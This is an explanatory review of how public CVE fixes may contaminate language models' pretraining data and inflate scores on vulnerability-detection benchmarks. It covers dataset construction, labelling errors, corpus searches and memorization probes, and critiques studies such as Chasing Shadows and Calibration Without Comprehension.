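# Pretraining contamination by public CVE fixes in language-model vulnerability evaluations

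## Public CVE fixes, vulnerability datasets and what contamination means

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that attackers can exploit, for example to crash it, read private data or run their own code. Researchers have long tried to find such flaws automatically, and many now use large language models, which learn to predict text and code from very large collections of both. Researchers usually test a model by showing it a piece of code, asking whether the code contains a vulnerability, and comparing the response with a known answer. Most of the known answers come from flaws that programmers have already found and fixed publicly on the web, which also supplies the models' training data. A model may therefore have been trained on the flawed code, the fix and an explanation of both before the test, so a right answer may not reflect any skill at finding flaws. Contamination means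 exposure to test material that could change the test score.

### From a flaw to a row in a dataset

Mistune is a Python library that turns Markdown, a plain-text format, into web pages. Up to version 0.8, its `_keyify` function put link and footnote labels in lower case and cleaned up their spacing, but left characters such as angle brackets unchanged. An attacker could hide a script in a label, and the script would run in the browser of anyone who opened the page. Adding one line of code fixed this flaw, which is a form of cross-site scripting.

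```python
# vulnerable, version 0.8
def _keyify(key):
    return _key_pattern.sub(' ', key.lower())

# patched, version 0.8.1
def _keyify(key):
    key = escape(key.lower(), quote=True)
    return _key_pattern.sub(' ', key)
```

The call to `escape` turns the dangerous characters into harmless ones. The two versions form a vulnerable–patched pair, the same function before and after its repair.

Whoever discovers a flaw like this usually tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, waits 90 days unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The maintainers then record the fix in the project's public history as a commit, the programmers' term for a recorded change. Mistune's fix commit is dated 21 November 2017 and has the message "Fix CVE-2017-16876". An advisory telling users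 which versions to replace often follows. The CVE record, a numbered public entry for one known vulnerability, came out on 29 December, more than five weeks after the commit. It lists the function, the file, the affected versions and the cause, a "failure to escape the 'key' argument".

*CVEfixes* (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2021) describes a script that downloads every CVE record from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST maintains. The script keeps the records that link to a fix commit, copies each project's repository, and saves the code from before and after the commit. The database links both versions to the CVE description, the commit message, a severity score and a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue. The answer to the question "is this version of `_keyify` vulnerable?" is then public in the commit, the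 CVE record and the dataset, as well as in any advisory or blog post about it.

A CVE's publication date can mislead a tester about whether the fix was in a model's training data. Bhandari and colleagues warn that this date generally does not show when anyone discovered the flaw or told the project. They measured a median gap of 28 days between publication and fix, with a mean of 172 and a maximum of 7,636. In RamseyK httpserver, a small web server, the commit that blocks a path traversal attack dates from September 2019, but the CVE record appeared in December 2022. A model whose training data ended in 2021 could have been trained on that fix, even though the publication date makes the vulnerability look newer than the training data.

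### Building datasets from fix commits

The five most important collections here are all built from fix commits. *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents Big-Vul, which contains 3,754 vulnerabilities from 348 projects. Its data came from crawling the CVE database and the GitHub repositories it links to, and collection stopped in March 2019. CVEfixes, the output of the script described above, includes languages other than C and C++, and rerunning the script can add new entries. The first release covered 5,365 CVEs published up to 9 June 2021. *CVEfixes Dataset* (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2024) documents the July 2024 release, which covers 11,873 CVEs and includes before-and-after code for 138,974 functions.

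For *DIVERSEVUL*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) instead followed links from two security issue websites, Snyk's and Red Hat's, to 7,514 commits. For *MegaVul*, Ni, Shen and colleagues (2024) returned to the NVD. Because most references in CVE records lead to a bulletin or advisory rather than the commit, they also searched issue threads and pull requests across 28 code-hosting sites. They covered CVEs from January 2006 to October 2023. According to *SVA-ICL* (2025), which reuses the data, an April 2024 update raised the number of vulnerable entries from 17,380 to 17,975.

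Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built PrimeVul, introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, by pooling the commits of Big-Vul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and CrossVul, removing duplicates and relabelling what remained. A benchmark's contents can therefore have been public for years before its release. A function in PrimeVul may have been downloadable, with a label attached, since Big-Vul came out in 2020.

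| Dataset | First published | Projects | Fix commits | Functions labelled vulnerable | "Vulnerable" labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 2020 | 348 | 3,754 | 11,823 | 25% |
| CVEfixes, C and C++ part | 2021 | 564 | 3,614 | 8,932 | 51.7% |
| DiverseVul | 2023 | 797 | 7,514 | 18,945 | 60% |
| PrimeVul | 2024 | 755 | 6,827 | 6,968 | 86% or 92%, by labelling rule |
| MegaVul | 2024 | 992 | 9,019 | 17,380 | no published check |

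The counts for Big-Vul and CVEfixes come from Chen and colleagues, who used a version of CVEfixes with data up to August 2022. The other counts come from each dataset's own paper.

Linux accounts for a fifth of the CVEs in MegaVul, and twenty repositories account for 59.5%. People often copy, fork and repackage these well-known projects, so a model trained on public code has probably been trained on much of theirs.

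### The labelling rule and its errors

A fix commit does not list the vulnerable functions, so dataset builders need a rule for labeling them. The common rule, used by Big-Vul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and MegaVul, labels the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. It labels the new version, and any function the commit did not change, as safe.

But programmers often change more than the vulnerable code when they fix it. Mistune's fix commit also raised the version number and split an overlong line in two. Neither edit was inside a function, but if the long line had been, the rule would have labeled that function "vulnerable" because of a formatting change.

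To see how often this happens, Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 50 "vulnerable" functions from DiverseVul and 50 from Big-Vul, CVEfixes and CrossVul combined. They read each function alongside its commit, CVE description and developer discussion. In DiverseVul, 60% of the labels were correct. Another 18% were on functions unrelated to the vulnerability, and 12% were on functions changed only for consistency with the fix, for instance in how they call the repaired function. In the remaining 10%, the vulnerability was spread across several functions, so no single one showed it. In the combined sample from the three older datasets, only 36% of the labels were correct, and half of the Big-Vul functions were unrelated to any vulnerability.

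These percentages are rough. With 50 functions, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 72%, and the Big-Vul figure is based on even fewer functions. The standard was also strict: a "vulnerable" label counted as an error if the function contained only part of a flaw spread across several functions. Counting those labels as correct would put DiverseVul at 70%. Even so, the labels are wrong often enough to affect any score computed from them.

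Ding and colleagues replaced the common rule with two narrower ones. OneFunc labels a function vulnerable only if it is the sole function that the security commit changed. NVDCheck labels a function vulnerable if the NVD description mentions it by name, or if the description mentions its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. Manual checks found 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NVDCheck labels correct, close to the 94% for SVEN, a much smaller hand-labelled dataset. The narrower rules reduce coverage because they exclude commits with no qualifying function.

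NVDCheck selects functions whose flaw a public database already ties to a particular function or file. The labels that a tester has most reason to trust are therefore also the ones that could most easily have appeared in a model's training data.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and scores

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns to predict missing or following pieces of text across an enormous collection. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later phase that trains the model on examples chosen for some purpose. The training cutoff is the date when the developer says the pretraining data ends, which outsiders can seldom check.

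Researchers use these models to detect vulnerabilities in two ways. They can give a model an instruction and the code and ask for a verdict, without further training on vulnerability labels, which makes it a prompted model. They can also fine-tune a model on thousands of functions marked vulnerable or safe, which makes it a trained detector. Most recent trained detectors were also pretrained, so contamination can affect them too. One exception is ReVeal, a network that Chen and colleagues trained from scratch on graphs of program structure.

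Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of the vulnerable functions that it catches. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best detector in the DiverseVul experiments was a fine-tuned version of NatGen, a code model with 220 million parameters. Its precision was 51.8% and its recall 43.3%, which gives an F1 of 47.2%. It wrongly flagged 3.5% of the safe functions, which would mean hundreds of false alarms in a project with tens of thousands of functions.

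Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless on realistic data. PrimeVul's test set contains 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones, so a program that always answers "safe" is right 97.3% of the time but finds no vulnerabilities. F1 can also mislead, because it depends on the proportion of vulnerable examples. A program that always answers "vulnerable" has an F1 of about 5% on this test set, but 67% on a set consisting only of vulnerable–patched pairs. For such paired sets, Ding and colleagues propose counting the pairs in which the model judges both versions correctly, so a program that always gives the same answer scores zero.

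### Exposure, label exposure, memorization and gain

People who worry that a model "has seen the test" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

Exposure to the code means that a test item, or part of it, was in the training data. Training data that includes Mistune 0.8 contains the vulnerable `_keyify`, and data that includes 0.8.1 contains the patched version. Nothing in the function's code labels it as vulnerable or patched. Training on both versions therefore doesn't directly help a model tell them apart, and it could hurt accuracy if the model treats familiar code as safe.

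Label exposure is exposure to text that also identifies the vulnerable version. The CVE record for Mistune does this, and so does the commit, which shows the old and new lines under a message with the CVE number. The benchmarks themselves can also expose labels. In *PrimeVul_original*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, each function appears beside a field that holds 1 for vulnerable or 0 for not vulnerable. The maintainers of the *PrimeVul Dataset* repository have since added commit messages, CVE descriptions and NVD links. These help researchers who want more context, but they also mean that a single crawled copy can contain a function, its label and an explanation of the vulnerability.

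Memorization means that the model has stored particular training text in a form that affects its output. Training on a text does not guarantee this, and a page that appears only once among billions in the training data may leave no usable trace.

Testers ultimately care about how much contamination raises a model's score, and memorization does not guarantee any gain. A model might recite the description of CVE-2017-16876 when given the number but fail to connect it with an unlabelled function in a prompt. Or it might flag the old `_keyify` without any memory of it, since missing escapes are a well-known error. The gain is the difference between the model's score and the score the same model would have earned if it had never seen the test items in training. For a commercial model, nobody can observe that second score directly.

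When a label is wrong, remembering the truth can lower a model's score. For example, a dataset may list a function as vulnerable although the commit only changed its spacing. A model that remembers the advisory will correctly call the function safe and be marked wrong, while one that remembers the dataset row will be marked right. Such cases are common in Big-Vul, where about three in four of the checked labels were wrong.

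In the limitations section of the 2023 DiverseVul paper, Chen and colleagues distinguished between exposure to test code and exposure to its labels. They noted that CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, PolyCoder, two sizes of CodeT5 and NatGen were pretrained only on code. That code might have included functions from the test set but was unlikely to include descriptions of which code was vulnerable. RoBERTa, GPT-2, CodeGPT and T5 were pretrained on ordinary text, which could have included blog articles about the flaws. Chen and colleagues suspected this was very rare, said they could not measure it, and added that the models pretrained on text had performed relatively poorly anyway.

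The argument is reasonable for those models, though their training data did not completely separate code from prose. According to the paper, PolyCoder's training files included programmers' comments, which can mention security fixes. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT had no C or C++ in their code pretraining data, so it is doubtful that they saw even the test functions. All ten models were small, with at most 220 million parameters. The general models that testers prompt today learn from prose and code together, so testers can't assume that these models saw the code without any text about its vulnerabilities.

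Split leakage is a separate fault that is also often called contamination. It occurs when the training and test parts of a labelled dataset overlap, for example because both contain copies of the same function. Researchers can find and remove this overlap because they hold both parts, whereas somebody else collected the pretraining data and may never have listed its contents. Split leakage does not affect a model that is only prompted, because the model is not trained on any part of the dataset. A trained detector can have both faults, and cleaning the split does not remove contamination from its base model's pretraining.

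### How often published studies run the risk

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest count and also reports its own leakage experiments. It covers all 72 papers that appeared at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 or 2024 and made a language model central to a security question. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine methodological faults and then resolved their disagreements, with a larger group deciding the hard cases.

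One of the nine was data leakage, and 47 of the 72 papers had it or probably had it. The reviewers marked it present throughout in 15 papers, present in part of the work in 5, and "likely present" in 27. (A later passage of the study gives the prevalence as 57%, which does not fit these counts.)

Reviewers marked a fault "likely present" if it was highly probable but they had no explicit evidence for it. Their example is an evaluation dataset that was publicly online before the training cutoff of a model trained on web-scale data. The dates show only that the model could have been trained on the test material, not that it was, or that it memorized anything or scored higher as a result. More than half of the 47 cases are rated "likely present".

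The number needs two more qualifications when applied to vulnerability tests. Evertz and colleagues define data leakage to include fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so the number combines split leakage with pretraining contamination. Also, only 15 of the 72 papers were about vulnerability detection, and the study gives no separate leakage figure for them. The others covered topics such as jailbreaks, fuzzing and code repair.

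Of the 47 affected papers, 10 discussed leakage, including 7 of the 15 where it was plainly present and 1 of the 27 where it was only likely.

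## Tracing whether a fix was in the training data

The most direct check for exposure is to search a model's training corpus, all the text and code used to train it, for the test item. Testers can do this for only a few models because few developers publish their corpora. They also need to know what to look for, since a fix can appear in a corpus as finished code, a recorded change, prose or a row in a dataset. Only some of these forms include the vulnerable code or identify it as vulnerable.

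### How a fix reaches a corpus

The Stack v2 is a large public corpus of code. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024) assembled it from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves source code. They used it to train StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

The dataset includes only the latest revision of each GitHub repository's main branch, as archived in September 2023. A project that fixed a flaw in 2017 therefore normally contributes the patched function, or neither version if that code has since been rewritten. A project contributes the vulnerable version only if the fix came after the snapshot. The code has no label identifying the flaw unless a comment or changelog in the repository mentions it.

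Commit histories contain both the vulnerable and the patched code, but The Stack v2 leaves them out. StarCoder2's training data does include pull requests, proposals to merge a change into a GitHub project. Each example has the title, the description, the reviewers' comments and the changed lines before and after. One in five also includes an entire old file, and the rest include only the lines around the change. An example made from a security fix therefore contains the vulnerable lines, the patched lines and, if the title or description mentions a security flaw, a label identifying the code as vulnerable. Any particular fix is unlikely to be included, because Lozhkov and colleagues kept only 3.3 million of about 300 million pull requests after dropping those that nobody had approved or merged and thinning out the busiest repositories.

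Old vulnerable code mostly survives in forks and copies, because programmers copy files from one project to another and often never update the copy. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, measured the effect with World of Code, a research index of nearly all public version histories. For each file in The Stack v2, they checked whether any project had later changed that exact file. In the smallest version of the corpus, supposedly the cleanest, they found 19,944 files that someone later changed in a commit whose message names a CVE. Those commits name 6,947 different CVEs.

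Not all of the 19,944 files are vulnerable, because a security commit often changes other files too. The count also excludes every fix whose commit message has no CVE number. Still, the count is good evidence that a corpus can contain vulnerable code long after the fix. The median date of all the updates that Jahanshahi and Mockus traced, security-related or not, was June 2020, more than three years before the snapshot.

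Deduplication affects whether the vulnerable or patched version of a file stays in the training data. Lozhkov and colleagues grouped near-identical files and kept one from each group, preferring repositories with more stars and forks. The two versions of a long file usually differ in only a few lines, so they tend to be grouped together and only one is kept. Preferring popular repositories favours the maintained original, which is more likely to have the patch.

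The other filter removes code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The Linux kernel, which accounts for a fifth of the CVEs in MegaVul, has such a licence, so the filter should exclude it. But copied files often lose their licence notices. Jahanshahi and Mockus found about 286,000 files in the smallest version of the corpus that had first appeared in a project with a restrictive licence. *The Stack* (2022) reports that three weak copyleft licences (MPL, LGPL and EPL) were mistakenly classed as permissive in the first version of the corpus, and that the affected files were removed later.

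Advisories, CVE records and blog posts reach a corpus through web crawls and can cause label exposure even when they quote no code. StarCoder2's developers included similar text in their training data, namely GitHub issues, Stack Overflow questions and code-related pages from three existing web crawls, mostly programming blogs and tutorials. Such text is a small part of their data, but developers of general models train on far more of the web.

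Finally, somebody may upload the test dataset itself. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) found a personal copy of the QuixBugs repository in the training data of StarCoder, the predecessor of StarCoder2. The copy exposed all 40 of the small buggy Python programs in QuixBugs. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues removed files that matched five well-known benchmarks, but none of the five is about vulnerabilities. They also dropped JSON files of more than 512 lines, which would exclude a vulnerability dataset stored as one long JSON file. The filter would miss a copy that stores each function in its own source file, as QuixBugs does with its programs.

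| Route | Vulnerable version | Patched version | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest snapshot of the project | Only if the fix came later | Usually, unless rewritten since | Rarely |
| Commit or pull request | Changed lines, sometimes the whole file | Changed lines | Often, in the message or title |
| Fork or copied file | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Advisory, CVE record or blog post | Sometimes a short extract | Sometimes a short extract | Yes |
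| Copy of the dataset | Yes | If the dataset has pairs | Yes, including any wrong labels |

### Searching an open corpus

A search for an exact match is the easiest to run and interpret. Git, which most projects use to record changes, gives every version of a file a 40-character identifier calculated from the file's length and contents. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different identifier. The Stack v2 lists these identifiers, so a tester can search for a version of a file without downloading the source code.

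Take the Mistune flaw from the previous section. The tester downloads the project's history, finds the fix commit and asks Git for the identifiers of the file that contains `_keyify`. In these commands, FIX stands for the identifier of the fix commit:

```
git rev-parse "FIX^:mistune.py"   # the file just before the fix
git rev-parse "FIX:mistune.py"    # the file just after the fix
```

The tester then looks for both codes in the corpus's list. If only the first is there, the corpus contains the vulnerable version, probably through a copy in another project. If only the second is there, the corpus contains the patched version. Neither result shows label exposure. To check for that, the tester would need to search the pull requests and prose separately for "CVE-2017-16876".

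If neither identifier is in the list, the corpus may still contain the vulnerable function in another version of the file. Programmers had edited `mistune.py` many times before the fix, and each edit gave the file a new identifier, even if `_keyify` stayed the same. So the tester should repeat the lookup for every earlier and later version.

Searching the right list also matters. Lozhkov and colleagues trained their 3- and 7-billion-parameter models on the smallest version of The Stack v2, which should be a subset of the full version. But Jahanshahi and Mockus found that the lists for the two versions overlapped by only 26%, so someone who checked the full list could miss most of the code the smaller models were trained on.

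An exact match also fails if someone has changed a copy even slightly, for example by adding a licence notice. Chen and colleagues noted a similar weakness in their own dataset, where slightly modified clones could have escaped deduplication. A normalised match finds some of these copies by ignoring details that do not affect what the code does, such as spacing and comments. But normalising too much can erase the fix itself. Suppose a fix enlarges a buffer from 64 to 128 bytes. If the search replaces every number with the same placeholder, the vulnerable and patched versions become identical and the tester can't tell which was in the corpus.

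A near-duplicate match allows for larger differences. One common method breaks each piece of code into short runs of neighbouring words and calculates the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct runs that two pieces share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every possible pair would take too long, so developers first use MinHash to find likely matches. Zhou and colleagues applied it to two-word sequences and counted any pair with a similarity score above 0.7 as a possible duplicate.

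`_keyify` shows why it matters whether a search compares functions or files. Ignoring punctuation, the vulnerable version has 7 distinct word pairs and the patched version has 12. They share 6, so their similarity is 6/13, or 0.46, and a search for near-duplicate functions would treat them as different. If the rest of the file adds 3,000 other pairs to both versions, the similarity between the two files is 3,006/3,013, or 0.998, so a search for near-duplicate files would find either version but could not tell them apart. If the tester compares the vulnerable function with the file that contains it, the similarity is 7/3,007, or 0.002, so the search would miss the function even though the corpus contains it word for word.

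This last problem affects the main published search for vulnerability datasets in a training corpus. Zhou and colleagues compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with StarCoder's training data, including 14 million C and C++ files, and two people checked each possible duplicate by hand. They confirmed duplicates for 14 of about 1,930 samples (0.7%) in a vulnerability repair set built from Big-Vul and CVEfixes. They also confirmed 7 of about 2,730 samples in the detection dataset Devign, 4 of about 4,600 in the detection dataset D2A, and none of 100 in VulnPatchPairs. Zhou and colleagues concluded that leakage in software engineering benchmarks is generally minimal.

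For vulnerability datasets, these figures are better read as minimums. The samples are mostly single functions, while the training items were whole files, so an unchanged function could reach the 0.7 threshold only if it made up most of its file. QuixBugs was easy to find because each of its programs is in its own small file. The licence filter probably also lowered the rate for Devign, whose functions come from FFmpeg and QEMU, which have copyleft licences.

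A better search would split the corpus's files into functions, use near-duplicate matching to find candidates, and check each candidate for the lines that the fix removed or added. Tools for this are appearing. *SWHForest* (2026), for example, presents a layer for searching large code corpora by structure. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) looked up whole repositories instead. This is quicker, but a corpus can include a repository without including the fixed version.

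### When the corpus is secret

For most commercial models, a tester has only indirect evidence of whether a fix was in the training data. Evertz and colleagues collected what developers had disclosed about their pretraining data, and the detail varies greatly. OpenAI reported that the data for Codex, a 2021 code model, included 159 GB of code gathered from GitHub in May 2020, but for GPT-4 it mentioned only licensed, created and publicly available data.

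If a fix and everything written about it appeared after a model's true training cutoff, none of that material can have been in the model's pretraining data.

An open corpus can also provide evidence about what a secret one contains. If the vulnerable file is in The Stack v2, other developers who collected code from GitHub could easily have it too. Zhou and colleagues point out that CodeShell's developers reused StarCoder's data and DeepSeek-Coder's developers followed similar filtering steps. Not finding the file is weaker evidence, because a secret corpus may include the copyleft code and full commit histories that The Stack v2 leaves out.

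Evertz and colleagues used another substitute, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. They had asked seven models to complete functions and commit messages from PrimeVul, and none had reproduced any. To see whether the material had been missing from pretraining, they searched every Common Crawl snapshot listed in the GPT-3 paper for web addresses related to PrimeVul's repositories and found none. Although they could not exclude private data sources, they concluded that PrimeVul-style data was probably not in the pretraining mix.

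The search is too narrow for that conclusion. The GPT-3 paper dates from 2020, so its snapshots can't be later than that, but Evertz and colleagues tested 2024 and 2025 versions of seven models. Their developers could have used four or more years of later crawls. Only GPT-3.5, of these models, has a disclosed link to GPT-3's data, and OpenAI has not said what else it added.

Searching by address also misses most of the routes described above. It can find a page at the project's own address, but not a fork, an advisory on another site or a copy of Big-Vul. Developers can also collect code without using Common Crawl, and Lozhkov and colleagues got theirs from Software Heritage. The search found no addresses at all for hundreds of well-known projects, which is surprising enough to need a control, such as running the same query for a GitHub page that is definitely in the archive. The search is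 reasonable evidence that GPT-3's web data lacked the projects' own pages, but it is almost no evidence about whether newer models were trained on the code.

### CWE-Trace and the meaning of a shared CVE number

When testers can't search for the code, they often look for CVE numbers instead, and count a test item as contaminated if its number appears in the training data. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, argue that this is a poor measure of exposure. Their evidence comes from CWE-Trace, a benchmark of Linux kernel vulnerabilities they published in June 2026.

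CWE-Trace has 834 samples in 417 vulnerable–patched pairs. Two reviewers selected them from 1,020 candidates, removing cosmetic changes and cases without enough surrounding code to show the flaw. When a flaw involves several functions or files, the sample includes the relevant parts of each. The older set has 628 samples from CVEs up to 2024, and the newer set has 206 from 2025 CVEs.

Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight models without further training. They also fine-tuned three models on each of five vulnerability datasets, producing 15 variants. The datasets were Devign, PrimeVul, MegaVul, VDISC and LineVul (a version of Big-Vul). They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

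Each model judged vulnerable code and patched code, each with and without a hint naming a type of weakness to look for. The score is the average accuracy over these four tasks, with a missing verdict counted as an error. A model that always gives the same answer, or guesses at random, scores 50%.

| Untuned model | Reported or estimated training cutoff | Vulnerable code flagged, older set, no hint | Patched code passed, older set, no hint | Score, older set | Score, 2025 set |
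|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | September 2022 | 75.9% | 21.2% | 50.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | December 2024 | 84.4% | 16.6% | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 5.7% | 93.6% | 49.6% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 31.2% | 68.2% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | December 2023 | 96.1% | 4.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 2023 | 88.2% | 10.5% | 48.2% | 49.8% |
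| StarCoder2 7B | September 2023 | 16.2% | 64.7% | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | Early 2025 | 1.6% | 36.6% | 14.3% | 9.5% |

None of these models could reliably distinguish vulnerable code from patched code. DeepSeek-R1 7B labeled nearly everything vulnerable, while GPT-4.1-mini labeled nearly everything safe. Qwen3 4B scored far below chance because it often gave no verdict. The average over all eight was 44.3% on the older set and 44.7% on the 2025 set, with no sign of the drop expected if memorization had raised the older scores. All eight are small or older models, so the result may not apply to the frontier models of late 2026.

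Fine-tuning did not change this result much. The individual scores of the five Qwen3 4B variants average about 46% on the older set and 47% on the newer one, and those of the Llama 3.1 8B variants about 39% and 38%. The average for the DeepSeek-R1 32B variants fell from 40% to 33%. Much of that fall came from the variant fine-tuned on Devign, which gave a verdict on 96% of the older questions but only 50% of the newer ones. Its lower response rate need not have anything to do with memory, so the fall is not clear evidence of a memorization advantage on the older set.

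The comparison between old and new samples also has weaknesses. The vulnerable samples average 109 lines in the older set and 61 in the newer one, and the older set covers 74 weakness types, compared with 19 in the newer set. If the older samples are harder, exposure could have raised their scores and hidden the difference in difficulty. The dividing date also does not match every model's cutoff. CodeLlama's data ended in 2022, so it could not have included fixes from 2023 and 2024, although the comparison counts them as old. Some fixes for 2025 CVEs may also have been made before 2025.

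Zibaeirad and Vieira labeled an older sample "seen" if its CVE number appeared in the dataset used for fine-tuning, and "clean" otherwise. MegaVul contained 55% of the older CVEs, PrimeVul 34% and LineVul 18%. About 60% were in at least one of the five datasets.

Zibaeirad and Vieira then compared how much fine-tuning had changed each model's score on seen and clean CVEs. With LineVul, Qwen3 4B gained 33.2 percentage points on seen CVEs and 36.0 on clean ones, mostly because it had started giving verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 32B got worse on both. Llama 3.1 8B changed little on seen CVEs and got worse on clean ones, a difference one would expect if exposure helped. The researchers found no consistent advantage for seen CVEs across the three models and concluded that contamination had no detectable effect.

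Their explanation is that a shared CVE number does not guarantee that the model saw the vulnerable function. In CVE-2024-41010, for example, the kernel used a true-or-false value to record whether an object was in use, although several users could hold the object at once, so one could free it while another still needed it. The fix replaced the value with a counter in one file and changed the function `ingress_init` in another to increment the counter. A dataset that stores single functions would contain `ingress_init` but not the definition that makes it unsafe, so fine-tuning on that row would expose a model to the CVE number but only part of the evidence.

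Zibaeirad and Vieira also checked eight of the CVEs that CWE-Trace shares with LineVul. In all eight, the vulnerable function was only in the held-out part, so for those CVEs the models had trained only on functions labelled safe. They found that the CVE numbers shared with MegaVul often belonged to different functions in other parts of the kernel. Testers should therefore compare code, not just CVE numbers.

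The stronger conclusion, that contamination provides no advantage, needs more support. "Seen" refers only to the fine-tuning data. The clean CVEs were also public before 2025, so their fixes and advisories may have been in a model's pretraining data. The comparison therefore measures the effect of extra exposure during fine-tuning, on top of an unknown amount of earlier exposure in both groups. It cannot show whether pretraining exposure raised the scores of the eight untuned models.

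The low scores are another problem. Without a hint, for example, the LineVul variant of DeepSeek-R1 32B flagged 0.3% of the vulnerable samples and passed 98.4% of the patched ones. A model that gives almost the same answer every time will score about 50% on both seen and clean pairs, regardless of what it has memorized. A more capable model might make better use of the same exposure.

The result is stronger because Zibaeirad and Vieira repeated the vulnerable examples in PrimeVul, MegaVul and VDISC 15 to 20 times during training, which should have made them easier to memorize. Yet the models showed no consistent advantage, which suggests that fine-tuning on partly mismatched functions did not teach them answers they could reuse. Training on the exact test functions could still have an effect, since it raised a detector's score when Evertz and colleagues did it deliberately.

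The arithmetic behind the paper's main figure is also wrong. Zibaeirad and Vieira estimate that 84% of the contaminated samples had no usable memorization signal. They start with 281 samples, which is the sum of the overlaps with PrimeVul, MegaVul and LineVul, so a CVE in two datasets counts twice. They exclude 88 samples with the wrong weakness type and all 49 from LineVul, and say that about 16% remain. But even if no sample belongs to both groups, the number left is:

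281 − (88 + 49) = 144, or 51%

Any overlap between the 88 samples with wrong weakness types and the 49 LineVul samples makes the remainder larger. The paper's table lists 11 samples in both groups, which raises the remainder to 155, or 55%. The figure of 88 is slightly uncertain because the table lists only 84 wrong types, plus four MegaVul samples as neither right nor wrong.

Even 55% may be too low for the simplest task, judging code without a hint. A function with the wrong weakness type can still be correctly labeled "vulnerable", and a model that memorized that label could use it. Only the LineVul samples should be excluded for this task, which leaves 232 of the 281, or 83%. Other problems, especially the mismatched functions in MegaVul, could reduce this number, but the paper does not count those. The exclusion of all 49 LineVul samples also depends on the eight CVEs that Zibaeirad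 and Vieira checked.

StarCoder2 is the only one of the eight untuned models with a public training corpus, so a tester could search it to find which older samples the model was exposed to in pretraining. For each sample, the tester would look up the vulnerable and patched files in the list for the 7-billion-parameter model and search the pull requests and prose for the CVE number. The search might find little, because the licence filter should have removed most kernel code. In that case, StarCoder2's 40.8% on the older set would already be close to its score without exposure, and its similar result on the 2025 set would be no evidence that exposure has no effect.

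## Asking the model to reproduce functions and commit messages

When a developer keeps the training corpus secret, a tester can still look for traces of it in the model's output. The simplest memorization probe is a completion test, in which the tester gives the model the first part of a function or commit message from the test set and checks whether the model continues it as the original does. This needs only ordinary access, so it works on commercial models. But failing to reproduce the original is much weaker evidence about what was in the training data than reproducing it.

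### Running and scoring the probe

A completion probe on a vulnerability dataset has four steps.

1. Draw a random sample of functions or commit messages from the test set.
2. Cut each one in half and keep the second half as the answer.
3. Give the model the project's name, the commit identifier and the first half, and ask for the rest. Turn off web search, and set the temperature to 0 so that the model always picks the likeliest next token (a word or piece of a word).
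4. Compare the output with the answer, first for an exact match and then for an approximate one.

Chat models often repeat the first half before continuing. The tester should delete the repeated part before scoring, or text copied from the prompt will count as recall.

One changed word spoils an exact match, so testers also use approximate scores. Word-level Jaccard similarity applies the earlier Jaccard formula to the distinct words of the output and the answer. N-gram overlap looks at runs of n consecutive words or tokens:

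n-gram overlap = generated n-grams that also occur in the original / all generated n-grams

Suppose the missing half of a commit message is "escape the key before it is used in a link", and the model writes "escape the key before using it in a link". The original has 10 distinct words, the output has 9, and they share 8, so the Jaccard similarity is 8/11, or 0.73. The output contains five runs of five words, and none is in the original, so the 5-gram overlap is 0. The 2-gram overlap is 5/8.

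Jaccard similarity ignores word order, so an output with the original's words in scrambled order would score 1. The 5-gram overlap is better evidence of recitation, but it divides by the length of the output, so a model that writes five correct words and stops scores 100%. Testers should also report how much of the original the model produced.

### No matches on PrimeVul

Evertz and colleagues ran this probe on PrimeVul with seven models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. Each model received the first halves of 100 commit messages and 100 functions. No model reproduced any of them exactly, and no output reached a word-level Jaccard similarity of 75%.

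Safety training can discourage a chat model from reciting text it has memorized. To check for this, Evertz and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 complete commit messages, following an earlier attack that extracts training data from chat models. The tuned model still reproduced none of the original messages. The paper does not make clear whether the original messages included any of the 1,000. If they did, the test failed to detect text that the model had certainly been trained on. Otherwise, safety training is a less likely explanation for GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure to recite the messages, but the other six models were not tested this way.

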